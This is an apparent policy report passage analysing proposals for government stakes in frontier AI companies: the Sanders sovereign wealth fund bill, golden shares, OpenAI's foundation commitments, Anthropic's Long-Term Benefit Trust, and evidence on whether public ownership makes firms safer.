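| Tax paid in shares | Nothing | The company's other shareholders | The Sanders bill |

If the government buys shares at a fair price, the public gains only if those shares later do better than other investors expected. Buying on a large scale would also be very expensive. Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in the companies covered by the bill is worth about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Getting shares through a donation or a tax does more to spread AI's wealth, but other shareholders lose what the public gains.

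A share can carry several rights, and a government can hold some without the others:

- Income comes as dividends or as a gain when the owner sells. Young technology companies often pay no dividends.
- Votes let shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but not run the company from day to day.
- A board seat gives its holder a direct part in choosing the chief executive and approving big projects.
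- Information varies a lot. An ordinary shareholder in a listed company sees roughly what the public sees, while a director sees internal papers.

Income from a public stake is enough to share out a company's wealth, but making the company more careful requires votes, board seats or information. Under the 2025 Intel deal, the government has no board seat or special access to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. The golden share in U.S. Steel, by contrast, gives the president vetoes but carries no share of the profits.

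### The Sanders bill

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Its broad definition of AI includes AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, and models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would have to pay, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*.

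Under the bill, a company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, but if it sold another $2 million worth, it would pass the $200 million limit and owe a 50% stake in itself. A growing start-up would therefore have a strong reason to stay just below the limit. Moving abroad would often not help, because the bill would still treat a relocated company as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock and it did not have substantial business in its new country.

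Sanders's office calls the levy a 50% tax on stock, which sounds as though shareholders would hand over half of what they own. In fact the company would have to issue new shares. Suppose it has *N* shares and issues *xN* more to the government. The government then owns

*xN* / (*N* + *xN*) = *x* / (1 + *x*)

The bill requires the Treasury to end up with 50% of the company, so *x* must be 1. If the new shares equalled only half of the existing ones, *x* would be 0.5 and the government would own a third of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more. An investor who owned 10% would then own 5%. A company that underpaid would face a levy of 60%, or one and a half new shares for each old one.

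The tax would also recur, although its sponsor suggests it is a one-time event. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose the company raises $10 billion from new investors at a fair price. The new investors hold shares worth $10 billion, the government's half of the company grows by $5 billion, and the earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion. This is in effect a 50% tax on raising money by selling shares, which frontier developers do often and on a huge scale. They would probably borrow more instead, which would make them more fragile.

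The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so special founders' shares would give much less protection than they do now. Anthropic, for example, would have to create a second copy of the single share that carries 50.1% of its votes, and it is unclear how the two copies would divide that vote. With exactly half the votes in a company, the government could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. At a listed company it would usually win anyway, because many small shareholders never vote.

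A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four could belong to the same party, so a party that controlled Congress and the White House could still hold a majority. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

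The bill would also force companies to separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days. Google would have to spin off Google DeepMind. AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s. The bill also bars companies in other lines of business from holding an AI company, so, read literally, it would make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI. The separation is meant to give the public a half share in the AI business alone, but AI is hard to separate when a company uses the same data centres and engineers for AI and for web search.

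### How much each person would get

The Sanders fund could spend up to 5% of its average market value each year. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Reason's headline figure of $1,000 a month is twelve times too high. The table shows this fund and some smaller ones divided among 340 million US residents.

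| Public holding | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |

The OpenAI valuation comes from Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. A payment of $6 a year would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI. But the payments would total about $2.1 billion a year, a large budget for a more specific purpose. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to spend such returns on public computing, retraining, or AI access for schools and small businesses.

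Alaska is the usual model for direct payments. Its Permanent Fund has collected oil money since 1976 and now holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $123,000 per Alaskan, six times what even the Sanders fund would hold per person. The fund has paid residents every year since 1982, but the amount varies widely. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and the state has set it at $1,200 for 2026.

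The $1,030 is also uncertain, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could choose health care or housing over payments to individuals. The fund might also lack the cash. The bill does not require it to sell shares, and many AI companies pay no dividends, while OpenAI expected to lose roughly $14 billion in 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. The commission could vote for dividends, though the companies would then have less to spend on research, including safety research.

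Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would have put nothing in, but the payments they receive would still shrink. The Hoover Institution contrasts Norway's fund, which started with oil revenue, with Sanders's plan to transfer shares in private companies. Norway also spread its money across thousands of companies worldwide, whereas the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies' shares. Its payments would rise if AI took over much of the economy, which is when people might need them most, but they would fall in an AI crash that put people out of work. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that new technologies such as railways and the internet often brought too much investment and then a slump.

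### OpenAI's offer and Trump's partnership

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the Trump administration shares in the company in 2025, according to Semafor. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold shares in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), which would make it broader than Sanders's fund. But OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the proposal doesn't set a target size or a formula for how much each company should contribute.

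On 5 June Trump told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials had considered putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake (cited in BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*). A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary and that OpenAI hoped other developers would give similar stakes (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*).

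OpenAI's other shareholders would pay for such a gift. If the company issued new shares, Microsoft's 27% stake would fall to about 25.7%, a loss of more than $11 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could instead donate some of its own shares, but it would then have less to spend on its charitable work.

Anthropic was not in similar talks in June, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Sanders bill lists the company among supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates its position. Anthropic had included such funds in an earlier list of policy ideas, but warned that the proposals were not necessarily its own. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the company published in June 2026, takes a firmer view and ties its advice to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic would open capital accounts such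 as Trump Accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies. It considers sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and then only as options.

If a government waited until AI caused mass unemployment before taking shares in AI companies, the shares would probably be very expensive by then, and their owners would have more money to resist a levy. Taking shares early is cheaper, but the government would have to act before anyone knows whether the extra wealth will appear.

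None of these plans is close to happening. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service reported that the White House had released no details of its idea as of July, and no agreement to transfer shares has become public since.

### What the law allows

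Supporters of public stakes often point to Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion (Enki AI, *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*). The money came from awards under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, so the government exchanged grants for shares (CFA Institute, 2026). By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios, which made the stake worth more than $40 billion. Other chip stocks had also risen sharply, so the gain is weak evidence that officials are good at choosing investments.

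The Intel deal is also a weak legal precedent for AI developers. Intel was waiting for money that Congress had already approved, and the frontier developers have no such grants that the government could convert into shares. Axios reports that a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Fortune found that they had made little progress.

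The Pentagon has bought shares without waiting for a new law. It took 15% of MP Materials in mid-2025, then 10% of Trilogy Metals and 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 it announced a $1 billion stake in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defence contractor. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit authority in the defence bill for 2026, but Congress did not grant it.

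Officials have cited two existing sources of authority. One is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and expanding production. The Pentagon could argue that raising capital counts as a service that helps production. Press replies that those words originally referred to contracts for raw materials, and that a separate part of the Act, which expired in 1953, covered taking property. The Act also requires the president to certify a shortage and notify Congress, and Congress must authorise in advance any spending above $50 million. The president can waive some of these steps in an emergency, but no waiver has become public.

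The other source is a fund for strengthening the defence industry. In 2025 Congress gave it more than $8 billion, some of it for "investments", a word whose ordinary meanings include buying shares. But in December 2025 Congress listed the ways the fund may spend money and did not include buying shares. Press's argument seems stronger here, since Congress had an obvious chance to allow the purchases and did not.

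Courts have not settled the question because few people are both able and willing to sue. A company that has just received $1 billion is unlikely to challenge the deal, and most outsiders cannot show that it harmed them. The L3Harris stake may change this, because the Pentagon also buys rocket motors from the company. A competitor that lost a contract could argue that the Pentagon had favoured a company it partly owned. An AI developer could make the same argument if the Pentagon bought shares in one of its rivals. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would allow some equity investments through a single Pentagon office, limit their size and restrict them to certain fields.

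A compulsory levy faces a different legal problem. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill under the Constitution. They could argue that it takes private property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax on property, which Congress must divide among the states by population. The bill's drafters describe it as an excise tax on AI activity, probably to avoid both arguments. No modern federal tax has taken half the votes in a company, so it is hard to predict how courts would rule.

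### Foreign governments that already own shares

Several foreign states have bought stakes in American frontier developers while the US government has debated whether to do so. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Norway's oil fund owns roughly 1% of Alphabet and of Meta, similar to its stakes in many other large listed companies. These are mostly financial investments, and none gives a foreign government control of a developer.

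China uses public shares more actively. Government-backed venture funds have invested in AI companies there for more than a decade, often in return for a say in decisions. Among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71% got the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Officials seem to have used early stakes partly to signal to private investors which companies to back. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups. The fund can help new companies, but it is too small to influence the leading ones, since all of it would buy less than 0.1% of OpenAI.

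### Can a shareholder also be a strict regulator?

Shareholders gain when a company grows quickly and rules are light, so a government that owned AI shares would lose money if it delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes this point about voluntary stakes, which would reward the government for helping the companies to grow. News of OpenAI's offer broke on 2 July, while the administration was still deciding whether the company could release GPT-5.6 widely, and approval came six days later. There is no evidence that the two were connected, but if the government owned a stake, every decision about the company would raise the suspicion of a financial motive.

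*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that developers want public shareholders partly as insurance against regulation. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* adds that the hope of winning government contracts may be another motive.

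The financial temptation depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a delayed release cuts OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. With a 5% stake, the government would lose $4.25 billion, or $12.50 per resident, which is small compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The federal government already gains when AI companies do well, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. But it taxes the profits of all these companies, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic or Google.

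The temptation would be much larger with the Sanders fund. If stricter rules cut the value of all the companies by 10%, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. In Alaska, Governor Bill Walker halved the state's payment in 2016 and lost much of his support. His successor won in 2018 after promising bigger cheques. A commission that slowed AI for safety reasons might face similar anger.

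Some supporters would give the government non-voting shares, which would stop officials from using votes to meddle in the company, for example to make a chatbot friendlier to the president. But the conflict of interest comes from the income, which the government would still receive. It would still have a reason to want weak rules, and it would be unable to vote for caution.

An independent fund is a better answer, because it separates the people who manage the shares from those who regulate the companies, as Kalash recommends. Safety regulators have less reason to care about the share price if their budgets and careers don't depend on it. But the president may appoint both groups. The Sanders bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other independent bodies with similar protections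 while they challenged their dismissals in court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that both Sanders's and Trump's approaches risk turning AI policy into a means of state control.

Holding a broad portfolio would change a public fund's incentives. Suppose a risky release would add $10 billion to a developer's value but cause $30 billion of losses at other companies, perhaps by helping criminals to attack banks. A fund that owned 5% of AI developers only would gain $500 million, while a fund that owned 5% of every company would lose $1 billion and so have a financial reason to want the release stopped. The broad fund would still have no financial reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect share prices, such as most harm to people's health. It would also gain less if AI companies did become enormously more valuable, because less of its money would be invested in them.

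Sanders would have the public directors put safety and workers ahead of profit. *Reason* objects that such a company could not stay profitable and the fund would fail. This goes too far, since a very profitable company can give up some profit and survive. A more serious problem is that the bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates competing companies' conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, because the same commission would be pursuing the same goals on every board. If courts did enforce it strictly, the commission might be unable to make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together. Either company would then have to slow down alone and risk losing customers to the other, even though the public owned half of both.

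## Veto rights and charter duties without majority ownership

A government that cares about only a few of a company's decisions can hold a golden share, which carries a veto over decisions listed in the company's charter, instead of a majority stake. It can also rely on duties that the charter places on the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic already have charters with a public purpose, and in 2025 two state attorneys general used OpenAI's nonprofit status to win safety commitments.

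### The golden share in U.S. Steel

British governments made golden shares common in the 1980s, when they sold state companies but wanted a say in who would own them. The United States rarely uses them, as S&P Global notes. The main American example is from June 2025, when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received one "Class G" share. The government cannot sell the share, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath.

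U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs out of the country, or close plants before agreed dates, Holland and Alper reported for Reuters. The president can also appoint a director, according to PublicSource. Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but they are permanent. The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel* counts close to a dozen of them.

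Unusually, US Steel's charter requires written consent from Trump himself or a delegate while he is president, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce Departments hold the share's powers. In November 2025 Trump delegated his powers to an under secretary at the Commerce Department.

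The first test came in September 2025, when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, although it promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the share to block the plan, and the company dropped it within days.

The veto kept the plant running but could not create demand for its steel. A veto is more powerful when the company has already made a commitment. Nippon had agreed to invest $14 billion, so a veto over cutting that sum works almost like an order to spend it. A golden share in an AI company would likewise be more powerful if the company first committed to something specific, such as a minimum budget for safety research.

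### What an AI version could cover

| Decision | What a veto would add | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Officials can already block foreign buyers on security grounds. A veto would cover American buyers too. | License its technology to the buyer and let the staff move, as Inflection did with Microsoft in 2024 |
| Release of model weights | It would stop a step that nobody can undo | Publish a smaller model that it trained to imitate the large one |
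| Moving training abroad | It would keep the most capable models within reach of American law | Do the main training run at home and the later stages abroad |
| Dissolving a safety committee | It would preserve a body that can object | Keep the committee but cut its staff or replace its members |

A veto works best on the publication of model weights, because publication is a single, deliberate act. But many of the strongest models with published weights come from Chinese companies, which an American golden share would not affect. A safety committee is the hardest thing to protect with a veto, because a company can make the committee useless without dissolving it.

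Ordinary model releases are a poor fit. They happen often, and a veto over each one would amount to a licence without published standards.

The government would also need a way to get the share. Nippon accepted the terms because it could not buy U.S. Steel without its permission. A frontier developer that wanted approval for a merger or a large foreign investment might accept similar terms, but otherwise Congress would probably have to require them.

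### China's 1% stakes

China's version relies more on a board seat. Since the mid-2010s, state bodies have taken "special management shares", usually about 1%, in companies that carry online news and video. In April 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for about 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000. That price valued the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, when investors valued the ByteDance group at well over $100 billion, so the state was evidently buying influence.

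The stake gave the state one of three seats on the subsidiary's board, and the seat went to an official with a background in propaganda. The director reportedly has a say over content, investment and senior appointments. ByteDance says that it needed the state shareholder to get a Chinese news licence and that the stake does not affect TikTok. The social network Weibo sold the state a similar stake in 2020, and an Alibaba media subsidiary did so in 2023.

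The effect of these seats is hard to measure because the companies already employed censors and the regulator could already fine or suspend them. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that the Chinese state has similar influence over large companies whether or not it owns them, which would mean that a 1% stake adds little. Weibo's record fits this view. The internet regulator penalised the company 44 times in the first eleven months of 2021, after the state had taken its stake, and fined it again in December. The director may still have given officials earlier warning of Weibo's plans, but outsiders cannot tell.

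### When European courts allow a golden share

EU law protects the free movement of capital, so a government needs a good reason for any rule that might discourage investors from other member states. When Britain privatised the airport operator BAA in 1987, it kept a special share. BAA needed the government's consent to sell certain airports, and no investor could hold more than 15% of the votes. Britain argued that these were ordinary terms of company law, which any company could adopt.

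The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2003. It reasoned that the government had used its public powers to put the terms in place, and that the terms deterred foreign investors even though they applied equally to British ones. Britain had not offered a public-interest defence. It gave up the share, and the Spanish company Ferrovial led a takeover of BAA in 2006.

The Court does accept some golden shares. In 2002 it struck down France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine but upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies. Both governments wanted to protect energy supplies, which the Court considered a legitimate aim. But France could refuse large share purchases in advance without stating any criteria, so investors could not predict its decisions. Belgium's minister could object only to particular decisions about strategic assets, within a fixed time, and had to give reasons that a court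 could review. The Court later applied similar reasoning to Germany's Volkswagen Law.

Belgium's terms would be a good model for an AI golden share, even in countries that EU law does not bind, because they make the veto harder to misuse. An official who must approve a merger can ask for something unrelated in return. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critique of the 2026 ownership plans, predicts that officials in AI boardrooms will use the companies to "advance other political aspirations". The U.S. government has already moved somewhat in this direction with its U.S. Steel share, which it obtained through a national security agreement and then used to protect jobs at one plant, a purpose at best loosely connected to security. Because a threat was enough, there was no formal refusal for a court to review. Publishing every request for consent, with the answer and the reasons, would discourage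 such misuse, though it could not prevent private threats.

### Who can enforce a public benefit charter

A public benefit corporation relies on its own directors instead of an outside veto. They must weigh profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

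The law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. This protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

Outsiders usually cannot sue to enforce the purpose, because under the statute directors owe no duty to people who merely stand to benefit from it. Only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is also enough. At OpenAI, which is unlisted, a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic's listing lowered the stake needed to sue to $2 million, though people who buy that much may care more about returns than about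 benefiting humanity.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Nonprofits are easier for the public to hold to account. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control in 2024, the attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore had grounds to intervene. They agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan, after obtaining these commitments:

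- The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over who sits on the company's board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
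- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member of it. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to have no seat there.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

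The Foundation's approval rights amount to a golden share held by a nonprofit. The safety committee has more than a veto, because it can require particular safeguards as well as stop a release.

California's notice rule gives the state time to act but no veto. Under the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the 21-day notice period does not start until the state has all the material facts, and OpenAI must pay for any experts the state hires to review the change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These meetings could be more useful than the notice because they give officials a regular chance to ask questions before a dispute begins.

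The arrangement still depends on a few people. The Foundation's board could choose to give up its controlling shares, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. To address this, the agreement provides for yearly training on directors' duties, some of it from the company's own compliance chief. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's, which appears to satisfy the condition about separate directors.

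Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did at least try to use its power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid". Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review found that the board had fired him over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. A safety committee that halted a lucrative model could still face the same pressure, and nothing in the 2025 commitments protects it.

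### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave the trust the power to elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since the November 2026 listing, the trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats, and the founders normally decide the other three through their special share.

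| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it appoints | All | Four of seven, with a possible employee vote on one |
| Financial interest in the company | 26% of the shares in October 2025 | None |
| Power to stop a model release | Explicit, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it elects |
| Commitments to state attorneys general | Yes | None comparable |

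The trustees don't stand to profit, but they have less control over the board than their majority of seats suggests. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). If the designated director sided with the three directors the founders elect, they would outvote the trust's other three. Unless it alleged misconduct, the trust could then remove the designated director only if the committee or the employees agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together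 can overrule the trust.

An empty board seat also weakens the trust. In October 2026, one of the four seats it fills had been vacant since May, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, pointed out that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter at that time. The trust was also entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but neither it nor Anthropic had published the trust agreement.

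The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release could advise the board or replace directors, but could not stop the release themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that no explicit rule seemed to leave such decisions to the board either.

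The trust will gain power once enough founders leave and their special share disappears. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on, but sees it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. In October, its four members were a global health specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. The fifth seat was vacant, and because the members choose their own successors, they could appoint an AI safety researcher to it.

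## Whether public ownership makes firms safer

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are supposed to be more careful than ordinary shareholders because they do not have to put profit first. A government owner might be more careful for the same reason. No government has yet owned a frontier developer, so the evidence has to come from economic theory and other industries, such as power, water and carmaking.

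### When a contract cannot cover everything

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to run it. Its main example is a prison. A contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but it cannot describe every situation in which a guard may use force. A company can therefore save money without breaking the contract by hiring cheaper guards and training them less, even if the prison becomes more violent.

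In the model, a manager runs the facility and can put effort into two things:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*).
- Effort *i* goes into raising quality. The improvement is worth *β*(*i*), after subtracting what it costs to provide.

Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The contract covers neither kind of change, so the manager and the government bargain over them later and split the gains equally. The manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly 1. In these conditions, a prime mark means the effect of the last unit of effort:

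| | Cutting costs | Raising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private contractor | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | ½*β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Public employee | (*λ*/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 | (*λ*/2)*β*′(*i*) = 1 |

A private contractor keeps everything it saves and ignores the harm to quality, so it cuts costs too much. It also does too little to raise quality, because the government has to agree to pay for any improvement and the contractor gets only half the gain.

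A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, and so has to take the harm into account. But the government could replace the employee and still keep part of the benefit of their ideas. The share that depends on the employee staying is *λ*, which is between 0 and 1. The employee gets half of this, which is a weak incentive to improve anything.

Suppose *c*(*e*) = 20√*e*, *b*(*e*) = *e*, *β*(*i*) = 8√*i* and *λ* = 0.5, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The contractor's first condition becomes 10/√*e* = 1, so *e* is 100. The public employee's is ¼(10/√*e* − 1) = 1, so *e* is 4.

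| | Ideal | Private contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Money saved | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Harm to quality | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Effort on raising quality | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Value of better quality | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Net gain to society | 66 | 12 | 39 |

The contractor saves five times as much money as the public employee, but the harm and the effort offset the whole saving. Public operation is better here, although it falls well short of the ideal. If quality improvements were worth three times as much, so that *β*(*i*) = 24√*i*, the contractor would produce a net gain of 108, compared with 95 for the public employee.

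Hart and colleagues show that public operation is better when the harm from cutting costs cancels nearly all of the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as strong an incentive as contractors to make them. Private operation is better when cutting costs does little harm, as in rubbish collection.

They also favour private weapons makers, because a government can test whether a missile meets its specification and because new designs are very valuable. They would keep the armed forces public, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason but might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting.

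The evidence on prisons was thin when they wrote. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper. In a comparison by the state of Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two public ones reported 21 and 51, although the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

### How well AI fits the model

AI safety fits the first condition well. Safety tests cost money and delay a release, and a developer can shorten them without breaking a contract or a rule, because there is no agreed standard for adequate testing. The resulting harm could easily exceed the savings. Hart and colleagues exclude that case from their main analysis, but it would strengthen the argument for public operation.

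AI less clearly fits the second condition. Making AI safer depends heavily on new ideas, such as better ways to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and private developers have produced many of them. But the best researchers are very hard to replace, so *λ* might be close to 1 in a public laboratory. With *λ* = 1 and the more valuable quality improvements, the public employee's net gain in the example rises from 95 to about 152, well above the contractor's 108. The government would have to reward its researchers for their ideas, however, and civil service pay scales make that difficult.

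AI also differs from the model in who pays for quality. A prison company has one customer, the government, which cares about quality and can pay for more of it. A frontier developer has millions of customers, who will leave if its chatbot keeps giving wrong answers but have much less reason to leave if it could help a stranger attack a power grid. A private developer may therefore have even less incentive to prevent that kind of harm than a prison company has to prevent violence.

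The biggest assumption is that the government wants what is good for the public. When Hart and colleagues relax it, a corrupt politician may privatise too much in return for bribes, and one who rewards supporters with jobs may privatise too little. With AI, the more likely problem is a government that wants to move fast, perhaps to stay ahead of China. Such a government would press its own staff to skip the same tests a private company would skip.

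### Public plants break more rules

A public operator still has to follow safety rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested whether American ones do by comparing public and private facilities under two federal laws. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people.

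Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be on the list of high-priority violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as missed water tests. The monitoring result is probably better evidence about management, since a utility can have a health violation because its river is dirty.

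Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. A public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. In Konisky and Teodoro's data, public facilities were also slightly less likely to be penalized in any way under the air law, and public water utilities were slightly less likely to face formal action, but those two differences could be due to chance.

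They give plausible reasons for this pattern. The manager of a public waterworks has to persuade politicians to pay for a new filter, while a private utility can usually pass the cost on to its customers. A fine on a city's waterworks takes money from the residents the law is meant to protect. Public bodies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court because its dam violated the law on endangered species, Congress exempted the dam.

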